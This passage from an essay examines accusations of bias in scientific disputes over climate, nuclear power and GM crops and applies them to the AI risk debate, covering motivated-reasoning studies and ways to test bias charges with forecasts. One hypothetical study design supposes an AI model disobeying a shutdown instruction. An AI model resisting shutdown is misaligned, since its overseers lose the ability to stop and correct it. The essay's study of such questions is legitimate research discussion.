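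In 2025, critics of a US Department of Energy report on climate change used both kinds of argument. According to The Guardian's *Trump team's contentious climate report makes a mockery of science* (2025), climate scientists complained that the department had hand-picked five "contrarians" to write it. Science Feedback's *Misleading U.S. Department of Energy climate report chooses bias over science* accepts that having only five authors does not invalidate a report, but considers their records suspicious. The scientists also examined the report's claims in a long review, *Climate Experts' Review of the DOE Climate Working Group Report*, edited by Dessler and Kopp (2025). The complaint about the authors gives readers a reason to be careful, but they need the rest of the review to find out what the report got wrong.

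### Whether climate scientists exaggerate

Skeptics have long accused climate scientists of exaggerating to win funding and attention. In *Climate change prediction* (2013), Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues compared earlier predictions with what happened. In 2001 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate science, predicted that the sea would rise by less than 2 millimeters a year. It rose by 3.3 millimeters a year from 1993 to 2006. Arctic summer ice also shrank faster than the models had predicted. The IPCC's first report had erred the other way, predicting more warming and a faster rise in sea level than occurred.

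Brysse and colleagues conclude that scientists tend to err "on the side of least drama" because their profession values restraint, which leads them to demand more evidence for an alarming conclusion than for a dull one. This is a form of motivated skepticism among the same scientists whom skeptics accuse of alarmism.

Fear of being accused of alarmism may add to the effect. In February 1992, NASA warned that an ozone hole could open over the Arctic that spring. The late winter was warmer than expected, no hole appeared, and newspapers accused the agency of crying wolf. A spokesman said NASA would put out no more press releases until it had "a complete story to tell". Jonathan Shanklin, who helped discover the Antarctic ozone hole, suggested in an interview that scientists' best guesses about future climate change were often more severe than what the IPCC published. If he was right, accusing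 scientists of alarmism made their reports less accurate. But Brysse and colleagues doubt that political attacks explain the whole pattern, because the attacks were fiercest in the United States and the IPCC draws its scientists from all over the world.

The evidence for this theory is limited. The predictions they examined are, as they say, a small share of those climate scientists have made. One of their main examples is the IPCC's 2007 estimate that the sea would rise by 0.18 to 0.59 meters by 2100. The estimate left out any future speeding up of the flow of polar ice because the models could not predict this reliably. Leaving it out made the estimate less alarming, but the scientists who chose to do so said this was the best judgment they could make with the information they had.

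Temperature forecasts have shown no clear tendency to predict too much or too little warming. *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) checked 17 projections, the earliest from 1970. Ten matched the warming that followed, four were too warm and three were too cool. Some of the misses came from wrong guesses about future emissions, which depend on politics and economics. When the researchers allowed for this, 14 of the 17 matched. Three of the original seven misses were different scenarios from a single 1988 paper, so the split between warm and cool is weak evidence about bias, but it does not support the charge of alarmism.

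The charge better fits how people used RCP8.5, a scenario in which carbon dioxide emissions triple by 2100. Hausfather, Peters and Forster (2026), in *On the death of RCP8.5*, explain that it came from around the 90th percentile of scenarios without climate policy, but that many people wrongly presented it as "business as usual". In 2026 the scientists preparing scenarios for the next IPCC report called emissions that high implausible. Eos' *Why the IPCC seems poised to eliminate its most extreme emissions scenario* reports that President Trump responded that the UN had admitted its projections were "WRONG! WRONG! WRONG!" The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *RCP8.5* claims that the scenario misinformed costly regulations.

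These critics are right that people overused the scenario. But researchers exposed the problem by examining its assumptions, without a theory about anyone's motives. In 2017 two of them asked whether the world had enough recoverable coal to produce such emissions. Retiring the scenario also doesn't make the danger small. Utrecht University's *New global emission scenarios* warns that more than 4°C of warming remains possible.

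### Whether doubters know less science

*The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy* (Kahan, Peters and colleagues, 2012) reports that Americans who scored higher on science and mathematics questions were slightly less worried about climate change. In the study, 1,540 adults rated the risk from 0 to 10, and their ratings had a correlation of −0.05 with science scores and −0.09 with mathematics scores. People who worry about climate change often assume that doubters don't understand the science, but if ignorance caused the doubt, people with higher scores should have been more worried.

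Values made a much larger difference. People who favored social hierarchy and individualism rated the risk 3.15 on average, and people who favored equality and collective responsibility rated it 7.4. Greater knowledge of science and mathematics went with slightly less worry in the first group (a correlation of −0.12) and slightly more in the second (0.08), so the gap was widest among the people who knew the most. The researchers found the same pattern for nuclear power.

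Kahan and colleagues suggest that people gain little personally from being right about climate change, because one person's opinion hardly affects it. But an oil refinery worker who worries about warming, or a Boston professor who calls it a hoax, may lose the goodwill of coworkers. People who are good with evidence can use that skill to defend what their friends believe.

A survey can't confirm this explanation, because it doesn't show what caused the opinions. The correlations within each group are also tiny, with knowledge accounting for at most about 1 percent of the variation. Later studies also did not replicate the related finding, mentioned earlier, that expertise makes bias worse. The survey is still good evidence against calling climate skeptics ignorant as a group. It does not help anyone decide how dangerous climate change is, since the explanation applies equally to the worker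 and the professor.

### Nuclear power: dread and complacency

Supporters of nuclear power accused the public of an irrational fear of radiation, and opponents accused the industry of complacency. The psychologist Paul Slovic spent years studying this fear. In one of his comparisons, members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organization, ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies, while experts ranked it twentieth. He argued in *Perception of risk* (1987) that well-intended policies may fail if policymakers don't understand how the public thinks about risk.

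Slovic found that people consider much more than the number of deaths. *Determining Risks with Statistics—and with Humanity* describes how his respondents saw nuclear power as involuntary, uncontrollable, unfairly distributed and potentially catastrophic, and dreaded it. Cars kill far more people each year but caused few of these concerns.

Someone can feel this dread without making a factual mistake. She may know that reactors kill few people in a normal year and still object more to a danger that could ruin a whole region and that she never agreed to. If an engineer counts only expected deaths, she and the engineer disagree about values. She is mistaken only if she thinks that reactors kill more people than cars do.

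Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2012) notes that the public sees high risk in nuclear power and nuclear waste but much less in medical x-rays and in radon, a natural radioactive gas. Most radiation experts think people overrate the first two risks and underrate the other two. The article attributes these differences partly to how far people trust those who manage a technology and whether they benefit from it directly. In *Chernobyl's Effects on the Perceived Risks of Nuclear Power*, McDaniels (1988) surveyed a small sample of people just before and just after the 1986 accident. They dreaded nuclear power more afterwards but rated its severity lower.

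The accident at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in March 2011, after an earthquake and tsunami, gave both sides evidence to cite. As many as 160,000 people had to leave their homes, according to International House of Japan (2026). Officials in Fukushima prefecture have attributed about 2,300 deaths to the hardships that followed the disaster, such as exhaustion and interrupted medical care. Some of the dead had fled the tsunami's damage rather than radiation. Nomura and colleagues (2013) found that residents of evacuated nursing homes died at 2.7 times the earlier rate. In 2021 the UN's scientific committee on radiation reported no harm to residents' health that it could attribute directly to radiation.

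These figures support the claim that avoiding radiation can do more harm than the radiation would. They don't show that the evacuation order was irrational. Officials didn't know then how much worse the accident would get, and residents would have received higher doses if they had stayed. The clearest mistake was moving very sick people without proper medical care. More than 50 hospital patients died during the move or soon after.

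The charge of complacency has stronger support. In 2008, engineers at TEPCO, which ran the Fukushima Daiichi plant, calculated that a tsunami there could reach 15.7 meters. The plant's defenses were designed for about 6 meters. Managers asked for more research instead of building a higher wall. The next year, the geologist Yukinobu Okamura warned a government panel about a huge tsunami in the year 869 that had left sand far inland. The 2011 tsunami was about 14 meters high at the plant.

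DW's *Japan's 'man-made' disaster* (2012) reports that a parliamentary commission blamed the Fukushima disaster on "collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO" and called its direct causes foreseeable. *Fukushima a disaster 'Made in Japan'*, from the nuclear industry's World Nuclear News, emphasizes instead that the commission singled out no organization and blamed Japanese culture. Japanese courts later acquitted three former TEPCO executives of criminal negligence, finding that the 2008 estimate was not reliable enough to have required the company to shut the plant.

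Geologists and engineers used sand deposits and calculations to work out how high the wave would be. Nobody could have worked that out just from knowing that TEPCO wanted to save money. But TEPCO's interests, and its closeness to the regulators, help explain why nobody acted on the results in time. The charge also led to a useful reform in 2012, when Japan moved responsibility for nuclear safety from the ministry that promoted nuclear power to a new regulator.

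### Genetically modified crops

Opponents of GM crops accused scientists of serving seed companies such as Monsanto, and many scientists thought the opponents were ignorant. In Pew Research Center surveys published in 2015, 88 percent of members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science said that GM foods were safe to eat, compared with 37 percent of American adults.

In 2016 a committee of the US National Academies reviewed more than 900 publications for its report *Genetically Engineered Crops*. It found no substantiated evidence that the GM foods on sale were riskier to people's health than conventional foods. The committee compared rates of cancer, obesity and other conditions in the United States and Canada, where people had eaten GM food since the 1990s, with rates in western Europe, where people had eaten little. It saw no sign in the trends that GM food was causing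 disease. But the committee agreed with critics that herbicide-resistant weeds had become a serious problem for farmers. It also found no evidence that GM crops had made American yields grow faster, as their promoters had promised.

Krimsky and Schwab (2017) reported that six of the committee's 20 members had financial conflicts of interest that the review did not disclose. The Academies replied that every member had complied with its rules. Readers who side with Krimsky and Schwab have reason to trust the committee's overall judgment less, but they can check the disease statistics separately, because those came from public health agencies.

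In another case, the charge of bias had some basis, but the accused were still right about the science. In 2012 the French biologist Gilles-Éric Séralini and colleagues reported more tumors in rats that ate GM maize. Other scientists objected that he had used only ten rats of each sex per group, from a strain that often develops tumors anyway, and the journal retracted the paper in 2013. Court documents released in 2017 showed that the journal's editor had signed a consulting agreement with Monsanto shortly before the paper appeared. He said the company had played no role in the retraction. Readers had good reason to be suspicious, but they could not learn from the agreement whether the maize caused tumors. A larger two-year study with European Union funding, published in 2019, found no harm to rats from the same type of maize.

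Some evidence also supports the charge of ignorance. For *Extreme opponents of genetically modified foods know the least but think they know the most* (2019), Fernbach, Light and colleagues surveyed adults in the United States, France and Germany. The more strongly people opposed GM food, the worse they did on questions about science and genetics, and the better they thought they understood GM food. The researchers found the same pattern for gene therapy but not for climate change.

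The questions tested textbook science, though, and someone who does badly on them may know a lot about herbicides or seed patents. Later research also complicates the link between ignorance and confidence. Lackner and colleagues (2023) measured overconfidence by how often people gave a wrong answer instead of saying "don't know". They found it most common among people with intermediate knowledge, who also had the least favorable attitudes to science. Ignorance may still cause some of the opposition. In an experiment by McPhetres and colleagues (2019), students who spent five weeks learning the science behind GM food became more willing to eat it. But GM food could be dangerous even if every strong opponent were ignorant, and it took feeding studies and health statistics to show that it probably isn't.

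### What does not carry over to AI

Writers on both sides of the AI debate have used these comparisons. Yampolskiy likens AI developers to tobacco companies. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who is also concerned about AI risk, argues in *Human Compatible* (2019) that the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima deprived the world of much of the benefit of nuclear power, so people who want AI's benefits should take its risks seriously. Andreessen draws the opposite lesson in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023). He calls the failure to build more nuclear plants perhaps the worst mistake in Western society in his lifetime and blames excessive caution. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021) compares technology companies' funding of universities with the tobacco industry's, but its subject is academic independence rather than extinction.

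Calling someone a "denier" implies that they reject an established finding. Nearly all climate scientists agree that people are warming the planet. AI experts agree on much less, as the surveys described earlier show. Neither a p(doom) of 1 percent nor one of 30 percent contradicts a settled result.

In the older disputes, scientists could also learn from past cases and experiments. They could compare climate forecasts with measured temperatures, study people who lived near damaged reactors, and feed genetically modified maize to rats. AI has had failures, such as the attack on Hugging Face, but no catastrophe of the kind in dispute. People therefore have to rely more on expert judgment, which makes bias both more important and harder to detect than in the older disputes.

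Financial interests are also harder to correct for in the debate over AI, because they can push people toward either alarm or reassurance. Tobacco and oil companies stood to lose money if the public believed the warnings, so listeners knew which way to correct for their interests.

Internal records could still expose dishonesty, as they did at Exxon. The comparison with tobacco would be fair if a company called its models safe while its staff estimated a high risk of catastrophe. A company would be guilty of hype if it warned the public of extinction while its staff privately thought the danger was negligible. The documents on OpenAI's lobbying in Europe, described earlier, don't show what its staff believed about the danger.

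## Are the two sides' biases symmetric?

Tobacco companies and the doctors who warned about smoking were not equally biased, and hardly anyone now says they were. In the debate over AI, each side says the other is more biased, while onlookers sometimes remark that one is as bad as the other. People who call the two sides' biases symmetric could mean any of four things:

1. Both sides have biases.
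2. The biases are equally strong.
3. The biases distort the overall debate equally.
4. The biases give a listener equal reason to discount what each side says.

Both sides can have biases without any of the other three being true. Suppose 10,000 people march through a city. The organizers, who usually count too many, say 15,000, and the police, who usually count too few, say 9,000. Both are biased, but the organizers' error is five times as large.

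Now suppose the organizers say 12,000 and the police 8,000, so the biases are equally strong. If nine of the city's ten newspapers print the organizers' figure and one prints the police's, the average published figure is 11,600, and the organizers have distorted the public's impression more. A reader may also have more reason to discount one count than the other. If the police always miss exactly a fifth of the crowd, anyone who knows this can calculate the true number. If the organizers' counts are a fifth too high on average, but range from accurate to 40 percent too high, nobody can correct them reliably.

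### Liberals and conservatives

Psychologists have studied the symmetry of bias most thoroughly in American politics. *At Least Bias Is Bipartisan* (Ditto, Liu et al., 2018) asked 951 website visitors how well the word "biased" described the average Democrat and the average Republican. Supporters of each party thought the other party's supporters were substantially more biased.

To find out whether either was right, the researchers pooled 51 experiments with 18,815 participants. Each experiment tested how people judged nearly identical information when it suited their politics and when it didn't. In one, people rated the quality of research on whether the death penalty deters murder. Every version described the same methods, but some reversed the results. In another, people judged a welfare policy that the experimenter attributed to either Democrats or Republicans in Congress.

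Both groups favored information that suited them. The average effect, expressed as a correlation, was 0.235 for liberals and 0.255 for conservatives. Within each experiment, the groups differed by an average of only 0.009, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.020 to 0.038. Seth Herd estimates in *Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias, and AI risk theory* that a bias of about this size is like rating the same evidence 4 instead of 3.5 on a seven-point scale.

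The averages combine experiments with very different results. In one on health care, the effect was 0.106 for liberals and 0.449 for conservatives. In one on several social policies, it was 0.536 for liberals and −0.201 for conservatives, who tended to favor information that went against their politics. Ditto and colleagues estimate that the true difference between the groups would fall between −0.175 and 0.175 in 95 percent of such experiments, so either group could be noticeably more biased on a particular topic.

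The result may also depend on how researchers define the groups. In the five experiments that sorted people by their opinion on the issue itself, the bias was 0.421 for conservatives and 0.168 for liberals. In the 19 that sorted them by general ideology, it was 0.221 for conservatives and 0.297 for liberals. This contrast narrowly missed statistical significance.

### The "false equivalence" dispute

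Baron and Jost (2019), in *False Equivalence*, denied that these experiments show that liberals and conservatives are equally biased. They argued that researchers had chosen the topics for other purposes, and in ways that tended to hide differences between the groups. Ditto (2019), in *Partisan Bias and Its Discontents*, replied that choosing topics for other purposes was a strength, because researchers who weren't comparing liberals with conservatives had little reason to steer the result. He added that a fair comparison needs topics on which both groups have similar motives and equal opportunity to show bias. Such a comparison is a good way to test whether equal motives produce equal bias, but one group may have stronger motives in everyday politics, and would then be more biased there even if the experiments are right.

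Baron and Jost also objected that someone with good grounds for a belief can rationally be suspicious of evidence against it, an objection Taber and Lodge had acknowledged to their own study. Ditto answered that prior beliefs should affect what people conclude from a study, but that people should judge its quality by criteria independent of those beliefs. His best example is an experiment in which people judged the same ballot mark to be a valid vote if it was for their own candidate and invalid if it was for the opponent, a difference that no belief about the candidates' merits could justify.

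His answer is less convincing for scientific studies. A cook whose thermometer reads 40 degrees in boiling water should conclude from her prior belief that the thermometer is broken. Likewise, someone with strong evidence about AI risk could reasonably conclude that a surprising study is flawed, but people with weak evidence often think theirs is strong.

Ditto also read Baron and Jost's paper as suggesting that liberals are less biased because their beliefs are closer to the facts. He objected that bias concerns how people reach a belief, not whether the belief is accurate. Two groups might reason equally fairly, yet one might hold more accurate beliefs because its news sources are better. He described the equivalence he had found as "psychological not moral", and said the results did not settle the wider debate over symmetry.

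Each team also suspected psychologists of bias. Baron and Jost thought researchers in the field felt pressure to treat left and right as equivalent, and Ditto thought psychologists, most of whom are liberal, might overlook liberals' faults.

### Why opponents look biased

Thomas Kelly's *Bias* suggests how both sides could accuse each other of bias without reasoning badly. He argues that our opinions about who is biased on a topic depend on our opinions about the topic itself. Suppose Ana thinks AI risk is very small, and Ben thinks every route to catastrophe is much more likely than she does. If Ana is right, Ben's estimates are all too high. Kelly defines bias as a systematic departure from a standard such as accuracy, so Ana can't consistently keep her own estimates and call Ben's unbiased. Kelly concludes that reason often requires us to think people who disagree with us are biased, even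 if we know nothing about their psychology.

Ben has to think the same of Ana. Each will see bias in the other whether their biases are equal, unequal or present on only one side, so their accusations don't help an onlooker tell which is true. If Ana used Ben's bias to support her own estimate, that would be the dogmatic dismissal that Ballantyne rejects.

A review of *Bias* objects that accuracy is the wrong standard for judging bias. People who once believed the sun went around the earth were following the evidence they had, so they were wrong but not biased. If the reviewer is right, Ana can think Ben has seen misleading evidence, but she needs a further reason to call him biased.

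Kelly doesn't think Ana and Ben must be equally entitled to their opinions. He suggests that someone who starts with accurate, unbiased views will tend to trust the right people and become more accurate, while a biased person will trust the wrong ones and become less accurate. The reviewer answers with a character called Truenorth, who has an inborn compass but no evidence that he has it. People blindfold him, spin him around and ask him to point north. He gets it right ten times, but nobody tells him so. He is reliable, but the reviewer thinks he has no better reason for his answers than someone who is guessing. If one side of the AI debate happens to be unbiased, its members may be in Truenorth's position, because they can't yet find out whether they are right about catastrophe.

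### Bloor's symmetry principle

The sociologist David Bloor recommended another kind of symmetry in *Knowledge and Social Imagery* (1976). He wanted sociologists of science to explain true and false beliefs by the same kinds of cause, instead of attributing the true ones to evidence and the false ones to politics or ambition. Someone who follows this principle has to ask how much money, friendship and evidence contributed to both skepticism and concern about AI risk, rather than explaining the skepticism by salaries and the concern by the evidence alone.

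This rule for investigating beliefs doesn't imply that the two sides are equally biased or that their beliefs are equally likely to be true. If two pupils each copy the answer to a sum from a neighbor, the same kind of cause explains both answers, but one may be right and the other wrong.

The philosopher Larry Laudan objected in 1981 that a belief reached by weighing evidence may need a different kind of explanation from one reached without doing so. People investigating the AI debate can accept this objection as long as they check how each person reached a belief before choosing the explanation, which C. S. Lewis's bulverist does only for himself.

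### Which side of the AI debate is more biased

Both sides of the AI risk debate almost certainly have biases, since many influences on expert opinion can push in either direction. It is much harder to show that one side's biases are stronger.

The argument against people concerned about AI risk begins with the selection effect described earlier. In a small field, the same opinion can also easily reach someone several times. If a respected researcher's warning has a likelihood ratio of 4, it should raise Ben's estimate from 10 percent to 31 percent. If a colleague then repeats the warning and Ben mistakes it for an independent judgment, he multiplies the odds by 4 again and reaches 64 percent. Herd calls this double-counting. He suggests that people could largely avoid it by stating their own view separately from the view they hold after accounting for other people's opinions.

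Ben may have had no way of knowing that his colleague was repeating someone else. Kelly argues in *Some Surprising Truths about Bias* that a person's social environment can make them biased even if their thinking works perfectly. The same could happen to a skeptic in a university department where everyone repeats one professor's dismissal of AI risk, though a small field with few independent voices is probably more vulnerable.

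Critics also say that people concerned about AI risk make unfalsifiable claims, because a prediction that AI will eventually kill everyone is compatible with any number of years without a catastrophe. But those years can't establish that a catastrophe will never come, either. Herd cites the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who concluded in 2009 that experts' intuitions are reliable only where there are stable patterns to learn, plenty of practice, and quick, clear feedback. Chess players and firefighters work under these conditions, but nobody forecasting an AI catastrophe does, so a mistaken intuition on either side can go uncorrected for a long time.

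The argument against skeptics is that they have more to gain from their opinion. Far more people earn their living by building and selling AI than by warning about it. Expecting a good future is also more comfortable than expecting extinction, and each year without a catastrophe makes the next year feel safer. Herd describes motivated reasoning as a faint unpleasant feeling that turns people's attention away from a thought before they have consciously faced it. An engineer might feel it when she begins to suspect that her work is dangerous, because she would have to rethink her career, though a safety researcher who began to suspect that AI was safe would have to rethink his too.

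Some of these arguments are about how far a bias spreads. A company can pay for lobbying and advertising, so its bias may influence more lawmakers than a professor's equally strong bias would. But the concerned write most of the detailed literature on AI catastrophe, so their biases probably have more influence than the other side's on students who read it.

The case for rough symmetry is that motivated reasoning seems to be a general human tendency, and each side has motives that could bias it in either direction. The political experiments support symmetry as a starting assumption, since liberals and conservatives were about equally biased on average. But AI risk is a single topic, and on some topics one political group was much more biased than the other. The concerned and the skeptics may also differ more in their motives than the liberals and conservatives did.

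Even if the two sides' biases were equally strong, their testimony might not deserve equal weight, because the experts on one side might share a bias while those on the other were biased independently. Suppose three worried experts and three skeptical ones each have a 50 percent chance of giving their side's answer regardless of the evidence, and otherwise judge correctly 80 percent of the time. If the skeptics' biases are independent, their three reassurances are about 3.4 times as likely if AI is safe as if it is dangerous. If the worried experts share one bias, which affects all of them or none, their three warnings are only 1.5 times as likely if AI is dangerous as if it is safe. Someone who initially put the chance of danger at 10 percent should then lower it to about 5 percent. If the skeptics shared a bias instead and the worried experts' biases were independent, the same six opinions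 should raise the estimate to 20 percent.

### Comparisons that nobody has made

No published study seems to have compared the concerned with skeptics as Ditto and colleagues compared liberals with conservatives. Researchers could describe a test of whether an AI model obeys an instruction to shut down, tell half the participants that it obeyed and half that it did not, and ask them all to rate the test's methods. If the concerned rated the methods half a point higher when told the model disobeyed, and skeptics rated them half a point higher when told it obeyed, the two groups would be equally biased on that question.

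The researchers would have to divide the skeptics first. An optimist who expects powerful, safe machines would welcome a finding that the model obeyed, while a critic who thinks AI is weak might not care about either result. Grouping the two together could make skeptics as a whole look less biased than they are.

Such an experiment would measure only how people evaluate evidence, and Herd says no study has captured the combined effect of bias at every stage of thinking. No one appears to have measured how much each side's bias changes news coverage or lawmakers' opinions, or how closely the errors within each camp are correlated. Without those measurements, people who say that the two sides distort the debate equally, or that both should be discounted equally, are guessing.

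### Unequal stakes

The concerned sometimes look biased because they demand costly action against a danger that they themselves consider unlikely. But mistakes can differ in cost, as in the earlier example of the office fire alarm. If a precaution would certainly prevent a catastrophe, it is worth taking when the probability of the catastrophe is greater than:

cost of the precaution / harm from the catastrophe

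Suppose Ana and Ben both put the probability of an AI catastrophe at 3 percent. Ben thinks the catastrophe would be 100 times as bad as the precaution, so he would take the precaution at any probability above 1 percent. Ana thinks it would be only 20 times as bad, so she would act only above 5 percent. They disagree about what to do, but neither has a biased estimate of the danger.

A person with Ben's threshold will also warn of many things that never happen. If he warned of 100 separate dangers, each with a 3 percent probability, about 97 would not occur. Someone who took every warning as a prediction would think him an alarmist, even though his estimates were right.

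Stakes do cause bias when they change the estimate itself. If Ben said 30 percent instead of 3 because underestimating the danger would be worse than overestimating it, a lawmaker who then weighed the harm of a catastrophe against the cost of preventing it would count the stakes twice. Ana would make the same mistake in the other direction if she said 0.3 percent because she feared encouraging bad laws.

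## Turning accusations of bias into predictions

When Ben says 30 percent, an onlooker can't tell from the number alone whether he inflated it or sincerely started from a high prior. Watching how he responds to news may not settle it either. The political scientist Andrew Little has proved that someone with a motive can respond to every piece of evidence exactly as an unmotivated person with a different prior would. An accuser therefore needs other evidence, and the most useful kind is a prediction about who will turn out to be wrong and in which direction.

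### Why a motive can look like a prior

Little (2021), in *Directional motives and different priors are observationally equivalent*, assumes that people want accurate beliefs but also find some beliefs more pleasant than others. He returned to the result in a 2025 article. In his model, a wish multiplies the odds of the conclusion a person likes. If the evidence justifies certain odds that something will happen, she ends up with odds of:

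justified odds × e^(a − b)

Here *a* is how much she likes believing that it will happen, and *b* is how much she likes believing that it won't. If she doesn't care either way, the multiplier is 1 and she believes what the evidence justifies.

Suppose the evidence justifies a 50 percent chance that AI will do most of an engineer's work by 2030. Mia hopes it will, and her hope triples the odds to 3 to 1, or 75 percent. Tom has no hopes about it, but his prior odds were three times as high as Mia's, so the same evidence also brings him to 75 percent. Then both read a discouraging report with a likelihood ratio of 1/2, and both fall to 60 percent. An encouraging report with a ratio of 4 then takes both to 86 percent. They will keep agreeing whatever they both read, because Mia's hope multiplies her odds by the same amount as Tom's higher prior multiplies his. Little calls someone like Tom a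 "Fully Bayesian Equivalent" of Mia.

The result also undermines one defense of Mia. Showing that an unmotivated person might have reached her belief doesn't clear her, because in this model such a person always exists. Seth Herd, in *Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias, and AI risk theory*, adds that Tom can be criticized too. If two equally intelligent people disagree only because they happened to come across different evidence and friends first, Herd thinks it is wrong to call the process that produced their beliefs fully rational.

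### Evidence that can tell them apart

Researchers can ask people for their prior beliefs before showing them anything new. People who are good at reasoning had seemed to show more partisan bias about the climate, but *Reasoning about climate change* describes a recent study in which that connection disappeared once the researchers controlled for prior beliefs. Measuring a prior doesn't show where it came from, though. If Mia's hopes shaped her opinion years ago, a researcher who records that opinion today will find that she treats new reports fairly and will miss the bias already in it.

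Another method is to give people information that has a correct interpretation. In *Learning Together Slowly*, Hill (2017) measured all the quantities needed to apply Bayes's rule as people learned political facts. Their beliefs moved about 73 percent as far as they should have under the rule. They were also modestly biased, since they learned almost perfectly from information that agreed with their prior beliefs and less well from information that didn't.

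The economist Michael Thaler devised a neater test in *The Fake News Effect* (2020). He asked people for a guess that they thought was equally likely to be too high or too low, then showed them a message that the true answer was higher or lower than their guess. Since they considered both equally likely, neither message gave them a reason to think its source more or less reliable. Yet they tended to trust a message more when they wanted it to be true.

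Someone could run this test at an AI company by asking employees to guess next year's best score on a benchmark, then showing them a claim that the real score will be higher, or lower, than their guess. If they trusted "higher" 65 percent of the time and "lower" 45 percent, differences in their priors couldn't explain the gap, because each employee's guess already reflects their own prior.

Randomly assigning people a motive, as in the experiments described earlier, also avoids the problem. Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, combined random assignment with a test of whether the order of information matters. A Bayesian should reach the same conclusion from the same facts in any order. But if people learn which side they are on before they see the facts, a motive can affect how they read them.

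In Little and Nunnari's first study, participants read about real American ballot propositions, along with reasons for or against them and examples of politicians who had taken sides. An endorsement from a participant's own party moved opinions more than twice as much as a favorable reason did. Bias could explain this, but so could trust in the party's judgment. It made no difference whether participants saw the endorsements or the reasons first, so Little and Nunnari found no sign that partisanship had distorted how people read the reasons.

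In the second study, participants were randomly assigned to argue for or against a proposition. Those assigned to argue for it were more likely to say they would vote for it than those assigned to argue against it. The difference was about 7 percent among participants who learned their side after reading the information, and nearly 12 percent among those who knew their side from the start. Little and Nunnari tentatively suggest that activists and politicians may be more prone to motivated reasoning than ordinary voters because they spend so much time arguing. The same might hold for people who debate AI risk for a living, whichever side they take. But the experiment lasted minutes, and people who argue for years also hear many objections.

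The steps in a person's reasoning sometimes reveal their motive. *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026) describes two analysts who read the same reports of election irregularities and reach the same conclusion, one by updating a strong prior and the other by looking for evidence that favors the outcome he wants. A reader couldn't tell them apart by their conclusions, but might by the steps they took. A forecaster can make this kind of check possible by publishing the calculations she abandoned along with the one she kept.

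### A procedure for testing a charge

A listener often doesn't need to know anyone's motive. If laboratory employees regularly forecast too much progress, she should lower their forecasts whether the cause is their shares or sincere enthusiasm. Little's result doesn't prevent her from finding this out, because it concerns how people's beliefs respond to evidence and not whether those beliefs come true. An accuser can test a charge in four steps:

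1. Name the factor, the people it affects and the direction in which it should make them err.
2. Choose questions that will have answers within a year or two, including some on which progress may disappoint.
3. Put the same questions to people who know about as much but whom the factor doesn't affect.
4. Write down in advance which results would count against the charge.

The table applies these steps to a charge against each side.

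| | Equity makes laboratory staff overstate progress | Normalcy bias makes skeptics expect plateaus |
|---|---|---|
| People affected | Employees with large shareholdings | Skeptics who also expect too little change in other fields |
| Expected error | Forecasts too high | Forecasts too close to present scores |
| Questions | Results on tests that outsiders run | Results on tests whose scores have been rising |
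| Comparison | Colleagues with small shareholdings | Skeptics who forecast change well in other fields |
| Counts against the charge | Both groups miss by the same amount | Results fall evenly above and below the forecasts |

The charge about equity is better tested by comparing employees hired at different times than by comparing employees with academics, because people who expect fast progress are more likely to join a laboratory, whatever the effect of shares. Suppose a company gives every new engineer $200,000 in shares, and the price triples over the summer. An engineer who joined in April now holds $600,000, while one who joined in October holds $200,000, though they do the same work and hear the same news.

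Suppose both groups answer 20 questions, giving for each the score they think AI has an even chance of beating. Results should fall below an unbiased group's forecasts about ten times. If they fall below the April group's forecasts 15 times and the October group's ten times, the charge has some support. If the questions were independent, an unbiased group would overestimate 15 or more scores only about 2 percent of the time. The questions wouldn't be fully independent, because one disappointing model could lower a dozen scores at once, so the accuser should spread them over several years. If results fall below both groups' forecasts 15 times, the employees are too optimistic, but the size of their holdings doesn't explain it.

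The accuser should also collect these forecasts in private. An engineer who tells a reporter she expects a score of 80 when she actually expects 60 is guilty of hype, but her judgment may be sound.

The charge of normalcy bias is harder to turn into a sound prediction. If an accuser defines skeptics as people who expect AI progress to plateau, the skeptics will forecast less progress than other people by definition, so that result isn't evidence of bias. The accuser needs separate evidence, such as forecasts by the same skeptics about battery prices or epidemics that also stay too close to present conditions.

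Anyone turning a charge of normalcy bias into a prediction must also decide what "normal" means. Suppose the best score on a test was 20 percent last year and is 40 percent now. Someone who expects present conditions to last will forecast about 40 for next year, while someone who expects the present rate of change to last will forecast 60. Both expect things to go on as usual. After several years of fast improvement, predicting a plateau means predicting a break with the recent past, which is the opposite of what normalcy bias usually means. The charge therefore fits a skeptic who never looked at the trend better than one who gives a reason for it to stop, such as a shortage of training data.

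### The Maes-Garreau law

One accusation about AI forecasts has already been tested this way. The writer Kevin Kelly proposed the Maes-Garreau law, named after the computer scientist Pattie Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* defines it as the claim that most favorable predictions about a future technology will fall just before the latest date the forecaster could live to see. The suspected cause is a wish to be rescued from death, so the charge resembles the religious explanations of AI belief.

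The law predicts that forecast dates for AI will bunch up near the end of each forecaster's life. If everyone expected to live to 80, a 30-year-old would put AI about 50 years away and a 70-year-old about ten. Counting the forecasters who expect to live to see AI wouldn't test this, because a 35-year-old who expects AI in 20 years will probably be alive then even if she chose that date for good reasons.

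In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala checked the law against 95 predictions of when AI would arrive, 62 from experts and 33 from others. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute had commissioned two people to gather the predictions, according to AI Impacts (2015). For 65 of the predictions, *AI timeline predictions* compares the date with the forecaster's life expectancy, assuming that everyone lives to 80. Armstrong and Sotala found no support for the law, as *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes.

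AI Impacts also checked whether older forecasters expected AI sooner. If the law held exactly, the correlation between a forecaster's age and the number of years until AI would be close to −1, but it was −0.017. AI Impacts concludes that the law probably doesn't hold for human-level AI, or is very weak, or is hidden by some other effect. For instance, older people might be more cautious about new technology in general, which would make their predicted dates later and offset the effect of wanting to see AI before they die.

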